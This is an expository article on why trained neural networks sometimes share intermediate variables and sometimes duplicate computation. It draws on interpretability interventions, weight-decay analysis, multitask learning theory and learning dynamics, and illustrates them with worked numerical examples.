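# When neural networks form reusable internal variables: the role of computational cost

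## What a reusable internal variable is and what it costs a network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which a computer tunes on examples until the function's outputs are close to the desired ones. Between input and output, the network computes intermediate quantities, some of which serve more than one purpose. For example, a model that answers questions about a flag's country must identify the country to give either its capital or its currency. A *reusable internal variable* is an intermediate quantity that a network computes in one place and that several later computations read and depend on. The alternative is *duplicated computation*, where different parts of the network compute the same quantity separately.

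A shared variable makes a trained network easier to understand and correct, because there is only one place to inspect and change. If the network has several copies instead, correcting one leaves the others unchanged. Training determines which arrangement a network ends up with, rather than anyone setting it by hand. A natural guess is that the outcome depends on computational cost, since sharing a quantity saves some resources but uses others.

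### A small example

Suppose a network receives three numbers, a, b and c, and must output (a+b)c and (a+b)². Both outputs need the sum a+b.

The network computes in layers. Using different letters, the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) writes a layer as σ(Wh + v), where h is the list of numbers from the previous layer, W is a table of constants, v is a list of constants, and σ is a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The constants in W are called weights, and the constants in W and v together are the network's parameters. The parameters stay the same from one input to the next, while the numbers in h, called activations, change with the input. In a feedforward network, information only moves forward through the layers.

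A first-layer unit with weights 1, 1 and 0 on a, b and c outputs a+b when a and b are positive. Later layers can use this output to approximate (a+b)c and (a+b)². The shared design uses one such unit for both computations, while the duplicated design uses two units with identical weights, one for each output.

The two designs give the same answer on every input, so neither testing their behaviour nor measuring their error on the task can distinguish them. Training, as *From Horner's rule to neural networks* (2026) describes it, usually starts from random weights. The computer measures the error, computes the gradient (how the error would change with a small change in each weight), moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. If only error counts, the two designs tie. Engineers often add *weight decay*, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Other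 things being equal, this favours the shared design, where the weights that form the sum add 1² + 1² = 2 to the penalty, compared with 4 in the duplicated design.

The training algorithm itself reuses intermediate results. It stores them during the forward pass, and during the backward pass it uses one partial result to compute several gradients. Programmers built this reuse into the algorithm, whereas any reuse in the network's weights has to be learned.

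### Three tests

Let a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, so that the sum is 5 and the outputs are 20 and 25. The sum counts as a reusable internal variable if it passes three tests:

1. An observer can read its value from the activations.
2. Several later computations, here both outputs, depend on those activations.
3. A change to the activations changes all of these computations consistently, as if the sum itself had changed.

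To read a variable, researchers mostly train a *probe*, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from a network's activations. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) points out that the individual numbers in an activation vector often have no clear meaning, and that a variable may instead occupy a direction or a small subspace, meaning a weighted combination of many units.

Testing for dependence and consistency requires an *intervention*, in which the researcher changes an activation or a weight and watches the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the standard version with a network that adds three numbers. It receives 1, 2 and 3, and would normally output 6. The researcher replaces the activations thought to hold the sum of the first two numbers with the ones that arise when the input is 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the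 output becomes 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

The same swap distinguishes the two designs above. If we swap in the sum from an input where a+b is 7, the shared design outputs 28 and 49. In the duplicated design, editing only the copy used for the product gives 28 and 25, which no single value of a+b can produce while c stays at 4. If the outputs stay at 20 and 25, the edited activations carried the sum but did not affect the result.

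That last outcome can happen, so being able to read a variable from a network does little to prove that the network uses it. Geiger and colleagues give an example with exact weights. Three units receive the inputs x, y and z. One computes x+y, one computes x+y+z, and one copies z. The output depends only on the unit that computes x+y+z. A probe recovers x+y perfectly from the first unit, even though removing that unit would not change the output.

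Trained networks show the same gap. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count up to ten objects. In its final layers, a probe on the image patches that contained objects recovered the total count with over 90 per cent accuracy, yet swapping those patches' activations between images did not alter the answer. In the middle layers the probe did poorly on the object patches, but a swap there could turn an answer of 1 into 2. So a probe can miss a quantity that matters as well as find one that does not. (The middle-layer signal was rough: with three or four objects, swaps pushed the answer the right way but often fell short of the full count.)

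Whether a network uses a quantity that can be read from its activations can also depend on the task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a passage in Spanish and could read the word "Spanish" from its activations whatever they asked it to do. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations, the model answered "French" when asked to name the language and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

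Consistency is the most demanding test, and real models tend to pass it only in part. Gurnee and colleagues also swapped concepts, such as France for China, while asking for the capital, the language or the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the model's top answer matched the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit. The failures were concentrated where the original concept had been only faintly readable, so some were probably caused by a poor edit rather than a missing variable.

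It is hard to know how wide an edit should be. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, showed a model the Canadian flag and replaced Canada with Australia in its activations. A narrow edit, along the directions for the countries' names, changed the model's answer about the country, but it still gave Ottawa as the capital. An edit along 25 directions per country also changed the capital answer to Canberra. The narrow edit may have caught only part of a single variable, or the wide edit may have changed two copies at once, which would make duplicated computation look shared. Over 50 flags, editing five well-chosen directions redirected nearly every capital answer, while editing about eight cruder ones redirected fewer than half. This favours the first explanation, because the choice of directions mattered more than their number, but it does not rule out the second.

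Sometimes a network has no clean intermediate variable. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that in a GPT model that adds three numbers, swapping each possible partial sum worked only some of the time across layers 5 to 11. The model seems to move gradually from the inputs to the total, without a distinct step that computes the sum of two of them. A quantity can therefore be a variable to a greater or lesser degree, which the three tests measure.

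### Reusing a value and reusing a function

After computing the sum, the example network still has to do two multiplications, (a+b) times c and (a+b) times itself. It can save resources through two kinds of reuse. *Value reuse* means that several later computations use one computed result held in the activations, as both multiplications use the sum here. *Function reuse* means that the same weights carry out the same operation in several places or at several steps, as a single multiplier would here if it computed both products.

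A feedforward network can easily reuse a value, because a unit can have any number of outgoing connections. Reusing a function is harder, because the weights that multiply two numbers can act on only one pair per pass, and computing a second product in the same pass requires a second multiplier. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) tested whether a network would use one adder for two separate sums. Because of this limit, the feedforward network had to receive the sums in two passes for sharing to be possible, and the paper still found specialized parts with little reuse.

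A late result also cannot go back through early weights. If the first layer contains a good adder and the network needs to add something to a product that it finishes in layer five, it cannot use that adder. The transformer, the design behind most language models, has the same restriction. It reuses functions by applying the same weights at every position in a text, but each layer normally has its own weights. A model that looks up one fact and then needs a second lookup may therefore have to store facts twice, once early and once late. Tang and Lu (2026) note in *Turbo Connection* that sending a position's late activations back to its own early layers would create a circular dependency within a single pass. They instead sent late activations to the early layers of the *next* position. With this change, one small model's accuracy at deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd number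 of ones rose from 53.78 to 100 per cent.

Looped transformers remove the restriction in another way, by running the same layers several times. In an ordinary transformer, every added block brings new parameters, and *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) presents looping as a way to make a transformer deeper without adding parameters.

Shared weights do not guarantee a shared operation, however, and function reuse in the strict sense requires both. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) raises the question of whether each loop repeats the same computation, since the activations may cause the same weights to perform different computations. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, studied attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. In five models, the same heads served several tasks, but what they responded to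 and how they affected later computation changed with the task.

### Reuse and modularity

Reusability is only one of several properties that authors attach to modules, though people often treat reuse and modularity as the same thing. Modularity has no agreed definition, as Sun and Guyon (2023) observe in their survey, *Modularity in Deep Learning*. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, distinguish structural modularity, in which a network divides into parts with dense connections inside and few between them, from functional modularity, in which the parts do distinct jobs.

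Neither structural nor functional modularity implies reuse. If the example network is split into two unconnected halves, one computing (a+b)c and the other (a+b)², it is fully modular in both senses. But it must compute a+b twice, because sharing the sum would require a connection between the halves.

A network can also be modular in structure without its modules specializing much. For two equal modules joined by a fraction p of the possible connections, Béna and Goodman use the structural score Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)), which reaches 0.5 when the modules are fully separate. Even when Q was above 0.4, which means fewer than about one in nine of the possible connections were present, their modules specialized only weakly.

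### The costs on each side

Sharing a variable most obviously saves *parameters*, because the network needs only one set of weights to compute a+b instead of two. It usually also reduces *weight norm*, the total squared size of the weights, which weight decay penalizes. *Energy* use usually falls too, because every extra active unit takes power to run, in a chip or in a brain.

*Wiring* can favour either sharing a result or computing local copies. A shared result needs connections to all the parts that use it. In a brain or on a chip, long connections take up material and cause delay, so local copies may be more efficient when those parts are far apart. Yet pressure to save connections is also said to produce modules, an idea that *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) calls central to its literature.

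*Depth* limits sharing because a network has to compute a shared result before the first computation that uses it. A network with few layers may not have enough of them to compute the result in a separate step.

Sharing a part of the network also causes *interference* between the tasks that use it. If two tasks each supply their own a and b at the same moment, one unit cannot hold both sums. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) describes a trade-off in which shared representations speed up *multitask learning*, the training of one network on several tasks at once, but limit how many tasks the network can later perform simultaneously. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) extends the finding from small networks to deep ones that process images.

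Finally, the shared solution is *difficult to find* in training. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the obstacle is routing. To use one part for several purposes, a network must bring different data to it in the same format, but the weights that carry data also transform it. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes a further complication with function reuse. The gradients from every use add up on the same weights, and each adjustment changes all the uses together.

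A single number cannot capture these costs. Le and colleagues discuss a comparison between a 12-layer block that runs twice and 24 separate layers, with equal training data. The looped model, with half the layer parameters, scored higher on mathematical word problems (34.3 against 29.3) but was worse at predicting ordinary text.

### A break-even rule

A simple sum still helps to show how the costs pull against each other. The following rule is an illustration with invented numbers, and it pretends that all costs come in the same unit. Let k be the number of users of a quantity, C the cost of building the computation once, r the extra cost for each user of reading a shared result, and i a fixed cost of coordination. Duplication costs kC. Sharing costs C + kr + i. Sharing wins when

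(k − 1)C > kr + i.

With C = 1000, r = 50 and i = 2000, sharing takes less computation than duplication once there are at least four users. For three users, the totals are 3,150 for sharing and 3,000 for duplication; for four, they are 3,200 and 4,000.

Sharing a quantity may never justify the overhead if the quantity is easy to compute and has few users. The sum a+b takes two weights to build and has two users, so even a small coordination overhead makes it more efficient to compute the sum twice. By contrast, working out which country a flag belongs to takes many layers, and the result can be used to answer dozens of questions. If reading a variable takes at least as much computation as building it (r ≥ C), sharing it saves nothing, however many users it has.

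Interference can limit the number of users for which sharing lowers the total cost. Suppose there is no fixed cost, but each pair of users interferes, adding a cost of 300. With C and r as before, sharing lowers the total cost for two to six users but not for seven or more, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of copies saved.

The rule applies to two finished designs, but gradient descent doesn't choose between finished designs. It starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that lower the loss. If no such series of steps leads to the design that needs less computation, training can end in the one that needs more.

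## Theory: when sharing a computation is the cheapest solution

The weight-decay count for the a+b example, 2 with the shared design and 4 without it, left out the outgoing weights, which carry the sum to later computations. A full comparison has to include them. In *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, Lippl and Lindsey (2023) calculate the full weight-decay penalty for networks with one hidden layer and several outputs, one for each task.

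### The weight cost of a shared feature

Each unit in the hidden layer computes one feature, a weighted sum of the inputs with negative results set to zero. The unit has incoming weights w and outgoing weights v, with one outgoing weight per task. It adds ‖w‖² + ‖v‖² to the penalty, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of the weights in w.

Many pairs of w and v produce the same behaviour. Doubling all the incoming weights doubles the feature, and halving all the outgoing weights cancels the change. Behaviour depends only on the direction of w and on the products m = ‖w‖v, whose entries are the strengths with which the tasks use the feature. The length z = ‖w‖ remains free. For a given m, the outgoing weights have to be m/z, so the unit's penalty is

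z² + ‖m‖²/z².

A large z inflates the first term and a small z inflates the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, at z² = ‖m‖, where it comes to 2‖m‖. Adding up all the units gives the smallest possible penalty for a network with given features and strengths:

2 × (sum over features of √(m₁² + m₂² + … + m_T²)).

Statisticians call this sum of roots the *group lasso*. Each feature has one root covering all the tasks that use it, so each further task adds less to the sum than the one before.

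Suppose T tasks all use the same feature with strength 1. One shared unit then costs 2√T, while separate copies for each task cost 2 each, or 2T in total. With four tasks, the shared unit costs 4 and the copies cost 8. With 16 tasks, the costs are 8 and 32. A seventeenth task would add about 0.25 to the cost of the shared unit, while a new copy would add 2.

The break-even rule in the previous section required a minimum number of users because it included a fixed term for coordination. Weight decay has no such term, so sharing has a lower penalty from the second task on (2.83 against 4 for two tasks). The gap probably widens with depth. For a chain with L layers of weights and one unit between successive layers, the same balancing argument gives a penalty of L × T^(1/L) if T tasks share the chain and L × T if they use separate ones. With four layers and 16 tasks, the penalty is 8 for a shared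 chain and 64 for separate ones. Real computations are wider than a single chain, so these figures are only an indication.

The formula also shows that weight decay discourages private copies, where each task has its own, but not redundant copies that every task uses. Two identical units that each serve all four tasks at half strength have a penalty of 2 each. Their total of 4 is the same as the penalty for one unit that serves all four tasks at full strength. Editing one redundant copy would move all four answers, but only part of the way.

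Sharing in this sense also requires the tasks to use exactly the same feature. If their features are strongly correlated but not identical, the penalty leads to separate units. Lippl and Lindsey tested this with features that had a cosine similarity of 0.9 (1 would mean the same direction). Training on both tasks together beat training on one task alone only when data were scarce. Training on one task and then the other worked better, because the second stage could start from the feature learned in the first and change its direction slightly.

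Near-matches between tasks can also harm learning. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* describes a network model of human learning that picked up two tasks faster when they had identical dimensions and similar structure. When the dimensions were similar but not identical, the overlapping representations interfered with each other, much as they did in people.

### Reuse against sparsity

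Tasks rarely use a feature equally. Suppose an old task uses a feature with strength a, and a new task needs it with strength b. Using the old feature for the new task adds 2(√(a² + b²) − a) to the weight decay penalty. If the feature is new, a is 0 and the increase is 2b. If a is 10 and b is 1, the increase is only about 0.1, compared with 2 for a new feature. Weight decay therefore adds much less penalty when a new task uses a feature that other tasks already use heavily.

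The lower penalty on heavily used features also favours spreading strength across several of them. Using such a feature with strength b adds a penalty of about b²/a, which grows with the square of b. Strength 1 through one feature adds about 0.1, while strength 0.5 through each of two adds about 0.05 in total. With new features, spreading does not lower the penalty, and the penalty favours *sparsity*, meaning solutions that rely on few features.

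Lippl and Lindsey prove that these two tendencies trade off exactly. Let p be the percentage change in the extra cost when b rises by one per cent, and q the percentage change when a does. A p near 1 means a strong preference for few features, and a q near −1 means a strong preference for old ones. For very small changes, p + q always equals 1, because doubling both a and b doubles the extra cost. An unused feature has p = 1 and q = 0, a feature with a = b has p ≈ 1.71 and q ≈ −0.71, and a heavily used feature has p near 2 and q near −1. So a network under weight decay may draw a little on many old features instead of isolating the one variable that the new task needs.

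These results hold for shallow networks with an explicit penalty on the weights. Lippl and Lindsey use the penalty as a stand-in for the implicit bias of gradient descent, which is much harder to analyse. In their tests on images, training on several tasks at once improved accuracy in a deep convolutional network but had no similar benefit in a vision transformer.

### Which variable the tasks require

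Weight decay can favour a shared feature only if several tasks need the same one. *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) defines what a set of tasks needs. Two inputs count as equivalent if every task in the set has the same answer for both. Grouping equivalent inputs gives the *task-relevant state*, the coarsest description of an input that still suffices for every task.

For example, a model that only has to name the currency of a flag's country may treat France and Germany as the same, since both use the euro. If it must also name the capital, it has to tell them apart. A third task, naming the continent, requires no new distinctions because the country already determines the continent. Adding a task can split groups of inputs that the model could treat as the same, or leave them unchanged, but it can never merge them, since two inputs that needed different answers before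 still need them.

The arithmetic example works the same way. With positive inputs, a network that outputs only (a+b)c has to preserve just that product. If it must also output (a+b)², it has to preserve a+b as well. The two outputs together determine a+b and c but not a and b separately, so the network may discard the individual values of a and b.

The definition concerns what information a network represents, not how the network arranges it, so a network could satisfy it with one copy of the sum or with two. Which one it uses depends on factors such as the weight penalty. But if a network represents two inputs identically when some task must separate them, no later computation can perform that task correctly on both.

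You can't tell from a network's success on a training task whether it has kept anything beyond what that task required. Meng and colleagues trained pairs of image encoders on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. They gave one encoder in each pair an extra objective, to preserve a chosen state. They then removed the output layer, froze the rest and fitted a new readout for new tasks. Across nine pairs, performance on the original task differed by 0.0036 on average, but with few examples of the new tasks, the encoders with the extra objective scored 0.1718 higher.

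A graded version of the experiment supports the idea that finer distinctions cause the improvement. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into broader classes of five. The researchers varied the extra objective in five steps, from drawing no distinction among the five to separating all of them. Average reuse rose at each step, from 0.2670 to 0.3213 in one network design and from 0.2811 to 0.3261 in another.

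Preserving a state helps only with tasks that depend on it. In another experiment, on synthetic images of shapes, every encoder scored perfectly on the original task, but the extra objective lowered reuse on a large set of new rules from 0.6410 to 0.6040. On tasks that did depend on the preserved state, the advantage shrank from 0.1715 with few examples to 0.0241 with full data, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The ordinary encoders had probably kept much of the information, but in a form that took more examples to read.

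A simple readout can perform better with less information if an earlier part of the network has already computed the variable the task requires. Meng and colleagues compare two representations of a pair of random bits. One holds both bits, and the other holds only whether they differ. The task is to report whether the bits differ, using a readout that can only compare a weighted sum with a threshold. The readout can answer perfectly from the second representation, but it makes errors at least a quarter of the time with the first, even though the first contains strictly more information.

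### A consistent format

A shared variable must also be encoded the same way each time a later computation uses it. Meng and colleagues tested this by scrambling a frozen representation in reversible ways, which preserved all its information. Without scrambling, the reuse score was 0.4096. Applying one scrambling rule to all samples made almost no difference (0.4099), since a new readout could learn to undo it. With two rules and no indication of which applied to each sample, the score fell to 0.3449. It fell to 0.2679 with four rules and 0.1836 with eight. When the rule varied from sample to sample, the score was 0.0154. Giving the readout the rule for each sample, so that it could reverse the scrambling, restored the score to 0.4096 in every case.

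This quantifies the routing problem that Csordás and colleagues suspected was causing the lack of reuse in their networks. If different parts of a network compute the same quantity in different formats, a single reader cannot use every version without conversion. The conversion increases r, the cost of reading in the break-even rule, which favours duplication.

### A limit on what the network can keep

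So far the network could keep all the information its tasks required. Stiles and Wornell (2026) ask what it should keep if it can hold only a limited number of bits about each input. They do not limit the number of parameters or the amount of computation.

In their mathematical model, the answer depends on how often tasks need a variable and how precisely. Let π be the share of tasks that use a variable, and let h be the signal-to-noise ratio of those tasks, which is high when a precise value of the variable allows a precise answer. After the network has spent r bits on the variable, the value of a little more information about it is proportional to

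π × h·2^(−2r) / (1 + h·2^(−2r)).

Suppose one variable is common but needs only moderate precision (π = 0.75, h = 16), and another is rare but needs high precision (π = 0.25, h = 256). At the start, the marginal values of added precision are about 0.71 for the common variable and 0.25 for the rare one, so the common variable gets the first bits. Once each variable has three bits, the marginal values are 0.15 and 0.20, so added precision is more useful for the rare variable. The optimal allocations become equal at a total of about 5.3 bits, and above that the rare variable gets the larger share.

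Stiles and Wornell trained an image network on tasks with these weights, using horizontal position as the common variable and vertical position as the rare one. As predicted, the position that could be read more accurately switched near 5.3 bits. When they swapped the two positions' roles, the effect reversed too. They designed this pair of tasks to show the effect, so the result does not indicate how common such reversals are.

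The budget also affects whether specializing helps a network. Using features from photographs of faces, Stiles and Wornell compared a specialist trained to predict five attributes, such as wavy hair, with a generalist trained to reconstruct the features. They tested both on four other attributes, including smiling and eyeglasses. The specialist did better at small budgets, but the generalist overtook it at about 17 bits with one compression method and 21 with another. At small budgets, the specialist used its bits for information that was more relevant on average, but it left out some of what the new tasks needed.

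Rarely used variables also take more data to learn. *The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe, 2026) studies tasks that all depend on a few shared directions in the input. When every direction matters to many of the tasks, the error in finding them shrinks roughly as 1/√(nT), where T is the number of tasks and n is the number of examples per task. With 100 tasks, the error is about ten times smaller than with one. When there are no more tasks than examples per task, the error for a direction that matters to only one task shrinks only as 1/√n, because data from the other tasks do not help to find it.

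### When a variable gets neurons of its own

A network can share a variable without dedicating a unit to it, because the variable may occupy a direction across many units. But a variable is easier to find, and to change without side effects, when it has its own units. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) work out when this arrangement also uses the least energy. Their networks resemble brains in that activity cannot be negative and both activity and weights use energy, which is measured by their squares.

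Take two variables, s₁ and s₂, that range from −1 to 1. The network can represent them with two separate neurons, s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, where the added 1 keeps the activity from going below zero. Or it can include a mixed neuron, s₁ + s₂ + b, with b just large enough to prevent negative activity. (Other neurons then have to carry the remaining information, since the sum alone does not determine both variables.)

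First suppose that the data contain all four corners, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), equally often. The sum can fall to −2, so the mixed neuron needs b = 2. Its average squared activity is 6, compared with a total of 4 for the two separate neurons, so separate neurons use less energy.

Mixing can require less activity when the data exclude the corner where both variables are at their minimum. Suppose the data consist of eight examples: two at (1, 1), two at (−1, 0), two at (0, −1), and one each at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each variable still averages zero and reaches −1, and the two are still uncorrelated. But their sum never falls below −1, so b = 1 is enough. The average squared activity of the mixed neuron is 2.5, compared with a total of 3.5 for the two separate neurons.

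Correlation between the variables matters much less than which corners occur in the data. Suppose that (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each make up 49 per cent of the data and the other two corners one per cent each. The variables are now almost copies of each other, so their difference is the obvious candidate for a mixed neuron. But s₁ − s₂ still reaches −2 in one per cent of the data, so this neuron also needs an offset of 2. Its average squared activity is 4.08, slightly more than the total of 4 for two separate neurons.

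Dorrell and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks that must reconstruct their variables exactly. If every pair of variables takes its extreme values in all combinations, the lowest-energy design gives each variable its own neurons. If some of these combinations never occur, whether the variables get separate neurons depends on how much of the range is missing and on the correlations. Because reconstruction must be exact, even a very rare combination can change which design is best. When the researchers allowed some error, combinations with a very low probability no longer affected the best design.

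The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks. One network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to output the pixel's region and its position within that region. Removing corner combinations from the training data made the hidden layer mix the two variables much more than adding correlations that kept those combinations. Without the constraints on energy and negative activity, the hidden layer did not separate the variables even when they were independent.

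In another experiment, networks moved through simulated rooms and tracked their own position and their displacement from a reward. They developed separate neurons for the two when some rooms had rewards in random places. When every room had its reward in one of two fixed places, some combinations of position and displacement never occurred, and neurons came to encode both. Dorrell and colleagues use this to explain why two rodent studies seemed to conflict. Rewards warped the firing patterns of the animals' position cells in the study with fixed reward locations, but not in the one that also included random locations.

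A neuron can also appear to encode a mixture of variables when it encodes only one. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded the position of one object. If an observer had known about only two of the objects, the neurons for the third would have seemed to respond to both of them because of the correlations.

### Winner-take-all bottlenecks

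In *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026) obtain separate units in a different way. All information in their network passes through a layer with several groups of units, and in each group only the unit with the strongest input is active. A simple readout then has to perform many tasks using weighted sums of these units' activities.

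A small example shows why this leads to separate variables. Suppose objects are red or green and round or square, and the layer has two groups of two units. One group could represent colour and the other shape. Or the second group could instead represent whether an object is "red and round or green and square", which still distinguishes all four kinds. But a task that depends on shape would then have to combine the two groups in a way that no weighted sum can, so only the first arrangement works when there are enough different tasks.

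Gutheil and colleagues prove that if the network performs all its tasks perfectly, each group of units represents one variable and each unit represents one category of that variable. The proof requires that every combination of categories occurs, that the groups match the variables in number and size, and that the tasks are varied enough to determine every category. Both theories therefore depend on which combinations occur, though for Dorrell and colleagues the extreme ones are enough. Energy drives the separation in Dorrell and colleagues' theory, whereas the narrow layer and the range of tasks together drive it in Gutheil and colleagues' theory.

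The theorem describes networks that have already learned their tasks. With five variables of five categories each and 30 tasks, three of five training runs reached perfect performance, and those three networks had the predicted structure. The theory requires at least 25 tasks here. In practice 20 could be enough, but with fewer, training did not reach the optimum.

A larger layer can make variables less separate, because the network can then solve the tasks even if its groups mix variables. In a version with ten units in every group, four of five runs succeeded, sometimes with several units representing the same category. In the fifth, a group that needed only three units for its own variable used some of the spare ones to carry information about another variable.

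### Interference between simultaneous tasks

The weight-decay calculation assumed that all the tasks concern the same input. For example, a flag determines one country, and the network can use that country to answer any number of questions at once. Sharing becomes harder when tasks with different inputs arrive together. If one task supplies 2 and 3 to a shared unit for a+b while another supplies 4 and 6, the unit receives a total of 15, whereas two separate units would give the correct sums, 5 and 10. The shared design can avoid this error only by handling the tasks one after the other.

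*Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017) uses the term *interactive parallelism* for many units working together on the same input. Most work on neural networks has concentrated on this kind of parallelism, which benefits from shared representations. Running several unrelated tasks at once is a different kind of parallelism, in which shared representations cause conflicts.

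*Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* recounts that Musslick and colleagues demonstrated the resulting trade-off between fast learning and multitasking in 2017, using simulations and mathematical analysis of shallow networks with simple artificial tasks. The result may help explain why people, who learn new tasks quickly, find it so hard to plan or hold a conversation while doing something else that uses the same abilities.

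*Efficiency of learning vs. processing* treats the choice between a shared and a separate design as an optimization problem whose solution depends on the environment. As an invented example, suppose the shared design takes 1,000 steps to learn and the separate one takes 1,500, but the shared design loses one step whenever two tasks arrive together. The separate design takes fewer steps overall only after more than 500 such occasions. If the tasks never arrive together, the shared design always takes fewer.

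## Theory: why training can settle on duplicated computation

The group-lasso formula shows that a shared feature can have a much smaller weight-decay penalty than private copies, but training may still end with the copies. *Learning the identity* (2026) gives a minimal example of training missing the simplest solution. Its networks had to output their input unchanged, which they could do by copying it in every layer. Instead, training often produced layers that were individually far from copying and reproduced the input only in combination. Runs from different random starting weights tended to reach the same kinds of solution.

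### A race between pathways

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies networks that are linear except for switches that turn parts of them on or off for each input. In this theory, training settles on the arrangement that learns fastest. When several pathways from input to output could explain the same data, little gradient remains for the others once one of them has reduced the error.

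A simplified calculation shows when training settles on a shared pathway rather than separate ones. Suppose two tasks need the same quantity with strength 1. Each task has a private pathway of two weights in a row. The tasks also have a shared pathway, with one incoming weight for both tasks and one outgoing weight for each. A pathway contributes the product of its weights. Gradient descent changes each weight at a rate equal to the error times the other weight in the pathway. For the shared incoming weight, the rate is the sum of two such terms, one from each task.

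Under these rules, the private weights grow in proportion to e^s and the shared ones roughly to e^(√2·s), where s is training time rescaled to advance more slowly as the error shrinks. With T tasks, √T replaces √2. If every weight starts at 0.01, then by the time the error reaches zero the shared pathway supplies 94 per cent of each output with two tasks and 99.8 per cent with ten.

The result depends on the initial weights. If all the weights start at 0.3, the shared pathway supplies only 65 per cent, because the private weights don't need to grow much to contribute. If the private weights start at 0.1 and the shared ones at 0.01, the private pathways supply 94 per cent. The length of the shared pathway matters even more. If it has one extra layer and every weight starts at 0.01, the gradient on each shared weight contains a product of two small numbers, so the shared weights grow by at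 most about a tenth before the private pathways have learned the task.

Saxe and colleagues analyse a larger case, with M kinds of input, M kinds of output and a task for each of the M² combinations. If P tasks run through each hidden pathway, the learning rate is proportional to √P/M² in the input and output layers and to P/M² in the hidden layer. With M = 10, pathways that each serve one task learn at a rate of 1/100 in every layer. If all 100 tasks share one pathway, the rate rises to 1/10 in the input and output layers and to 1 in the hidden layer.

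The advantage of sharing depends on how many combinations the network trains on. With M = 10, the network reliably settled on shared pathways once training covered about 40 per cent of the combinations, and it then handled the others without training on them. Tests on transformed images, with up to 10,000 tasks, gave a similar figure. Networks that started with large weights also learned their training tasks, but they kept separate representations and failed on new combinations. In all these experiments the researchers set the switches themselves, so the networks did not have to solve the routing problem that Csordás and colleagues suspected was blocking reuse.

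*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein et al., 2025) extends the theory to ordinary networks, which have to learn their own switching. On a small task with two possible solutions, the ordinary network closely followed whichever switched network learned faster. On a larger task, it had to list an object's properties, some shared across three contexts and some specific to one. Each context-specific pathway was active in two contexts rather than one, and produced some wrong answers that other pathways learned to cancel. More contexts and more layers strengthened this tendency. Learning speed therefore favours reuse, but not necessarily a clean variable that a researcher could edit without disrupting this cancellation.

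### Compositions that the data leave open

Slow learning can still succeed with enough time, but *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) identifies cases where more training on the same data never helps. Its model places each entity at a point and gives each relation a single displacement. To learn that relation x leads from A to B, the model adjusts the points and the displacement until A + x = B.

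Suppose that following x and then y always gives the same result as following z, so the displacement z should equal x + y. In the training facts, x leads from A to B, y from B to C, and z from D to E, and nothing else connects D and E to the rest. The model can fit all of these facts with any displacement for z by moving E. Its loss is then zero even though it has two unrelated versions, z and x + y, of what should be one quantity. Adding the fact that z leads from A to C rules this out, because z must then equal C − A, which is x + y.

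The general theory collects the facts into a matrix. Each eigenvector of the matrix is a combination of points and displacements, and its eigenvalue λ measures how strongly the facts constrain that combination. In a one-layer model, the error in each combination shrinks as e^(−λt/τ), where t is training time and τ is a constant. The model therefore learns strongly constrained combinations first and never corrects errors in those with λ = 0. The facts determine a law such as x + y = z only if the difference x + y − z consists entirely of combinations with positive eigenvalues.

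Rydel tested this on 200 artificial worlds for each network depth. When the facts determined all 16 laws in a world, one-layer models took a median of 4,000 passes through the data to learn the fastest law and 21,438 to learn the slowest. With three layers, the medians were 1,125 and 1,400. When the facts did not determine a law, Rydel added one linking fact and trained for 2,000 more passes. Accuracy on withheld compositions reached 77.4 per cent with one layer and 100 per cent with two or three. Without the linking fact, it stayed at 10.9 per cent with one layer, 3.2 per cent with two and 2.6 per cent with three. Extra depth can change which of the possible solutions a network learns, but it cannot make up for missing facts.

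The model has one displacement per relation from the start, so every fact about z already uses the same variable. A network that had to learn this arrangement could duplicate computation in more ways.

### The case for patchwork as the default

In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, a paper for a 2026 philosophy of science conference, Freeborn argues that networks usually end up with a patchwork of separate components, each adequate for some of the inputs. Freeborn gives three reasons: there are many patchwork solutions, gradient descent finds them early, and they are stable once the loss is low. A single unified solution needs conditions that counteract these tendencies, mainly sustained pressure towards simplicity and a regularity in the data that the network can represent.

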